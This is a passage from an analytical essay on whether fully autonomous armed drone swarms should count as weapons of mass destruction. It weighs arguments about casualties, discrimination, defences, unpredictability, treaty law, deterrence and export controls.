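Conventional weapons can also kill on an enormous scale. American firebombing killed roughly 100,000 people in Tokyo in one night in March 1945. Kallenborn says that 10,000 drones with large bombs and missiles would pass virtually any threshold, but so would a fleet of bombers, and few people call bombers WMD. Kallenborn answers that a bomber crew can choose to attack only military targets, while a fully autonomous swarm can't reliably do so. This distinction is fair, but it makes the whole case depend on the claim that swarms can't do this reliably.

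The rule on indiscriminate attacks applies to weapons of any size, so poor discrimination is already a legal fault in its own right. Three drones that couldn't tell a bus from a tank might be unlawful without being WMD, and a nuclear weapon is still a WMD even if it is aimed at a lone warship in mid-ocean. Viveros Álvarez replies that mass harm and poor discrimination go together in a large swarm, because no operator could meaningfully control thousands of drones. She supports the link between WMD and indiscriminate harm with two dissenting opinions by judges of the International Court of Justice, which don't settle the law.

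The other main objection is that defences could stop many of the drones. Kallenborn cites Paul Scharre, a defence analyst who wrote a reply to *Slaughterbots*, for a long list of defences that includes machine guns, lasers, microwaves, jamming and nets. Kallenborn agrees that there are far more defences against drones than against traditional WMD, and counts 537 anti-drone systems on the market. In the formula, defences would have to cut the share of drones arriving from 50% to 5% to reduce deaths from a 10,000-drone attack to 250. This might be achievable around a military base. *Drone WMDs Don’t Need Any New Technology* replies that nobody can protect a whole city this way, and that jamming a pilot's signal is useless against a drone without a pilot. The essay is probably right that coverage is the weak point, but it doesn't estimate how many drones would get through.

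A wider category might also weaken existing norms. If governments called explosive drones WMD but kept using them, the label might do less to discourage the use of sarin. Critics already dislike the term for lumping chemical weapons together with nuclear ones, which they say helped win support for the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Kallenborn answers with a 2012 poll in which 17% of Americans supported military involvement in Syria, rising to 63% if Syria used chemical weapons on its people. The question named chemical weapons, so the public didn't need the vaguer term to react strongly. This suggests that the label "WMD" may add little, and that applying it to swarms might not produce the same revulsion.

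### What unpredictability adds

Unpredictability doesn't increase any factor in the formula. For a given number of warheads, a swarm's maximum death toll is the same whether or not anyone can predict its behaviour. Unpredictability does change the chance that the swarm kills people nobody meant to attack.

Kallenborn describes one drone mistaking civilian vehicles for military transports and transmitting to the others that they are acceptable targets. In a repost of a 2021 article, Kallenborn again warns that emergent behaviour can turn inaccurate information from individual drones into collective mistakes. If about ten drones (1%) in the base-case swarm of 1,000 independently attack civilians instead of soldiers, two or three civilians die. If one drone's mistake spreads to all the others, 250 civilians die.

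This is the best reason to treat true swarms differently from the same number of separate drones. But the risk depends at least as much on a swarm's design as on its size. A swarm is less likely to turn one error into a massacre if its targets are independently confirmed and its permissions expire. Viveros Álvarez goes too far in arguing that losing control of individual drones makes a large swarm "intrinsically unpredictable". For example, a reliable geofence can keep a swarm inside a set area without an operator watching every drone.

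Unpredictability matters much less in a deliberate attack on civilians. The attacker may not care which civilians die, and would probably prefer a weapon that works reliably.

### What classification would change

Classifying armed swarms as weapons of mass destruction (WMD) would not ban them, because no general treaty prohibits all WMD. Separate treaties cover nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Two treaties would apply more or less automatically because they refer to "weapons of mass destruction" without defining the term. The Seabed Treaty would bar such swarms from the ocean floor, and the Outer Space Treaty would bar them from orbit. Kallenborn acknowledges that states might abandon these treaties rather than give up useful swarms, which could also free them to put nuclear weapons there.

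Classifying armed swarms as WMD would mean rewriting other rules, such as Security Council Resolution 1540, which requires states to keep WMD from terrorists but focuses on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Viveros Álvarez accepts that classification might bring no immediate restriction, but hopes the stigma would deter states and build support for a ban. The UN talks on autonomous weapons take place under a convention on conventional weapons, which suggests that states don't start by assuming these weapons are WMD, though it doesn't settle the question.

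The effect on deterrence could be more serious. Kallenborn wants governments to debate whether using such a swarm would justify military intervention. He suggests that an attack on civilians with 10,000 drones might justify it, but that an attack on a military base with two drones during an existing war probably should not. A firm threat to intervene could discourage large attacks on civilians, but a loose definition of a weapon of mass destruction could give a government a pretext for war.

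Opinions differ on whether swarms would themselves be good deterrents. Kallenborn argued in 2020 that they would be poor ones because the enemy may be able to stop them, but wrote in 2021 that they may be useful to states without nuclear weapons. *Drone WMDs Don't Need Any New Technology* argues that rogue states would find swarms easier to control than biological weapons and more effective against a city than chemical ones.

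Export controls would be hard to apply because drones and their parts have many civilian and ordinary military uses. An inspector can't tell whether a drone is fully autonomous by looking at it, because autonomy is mostly in the code. Kallenborn suggests examining crashed drones and counting the armed drones in a swarm, on the assumption that a very large swarm must be largely autonomous. He also proposes controls on complete armed swarms and on software that lets drones collaborate and choose targets. These seem more workable than controls on the drones themselves, but software is easy to copy.

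A treaty could instead limit the number of drones in a swarm, say to 1,000. Kallenborn concedes that an enemy might then build a swarm of 999, but argues that this would still be easier to plan for than one of 10,000. However, an army could own ten swarms of 999 and link them with a software update.
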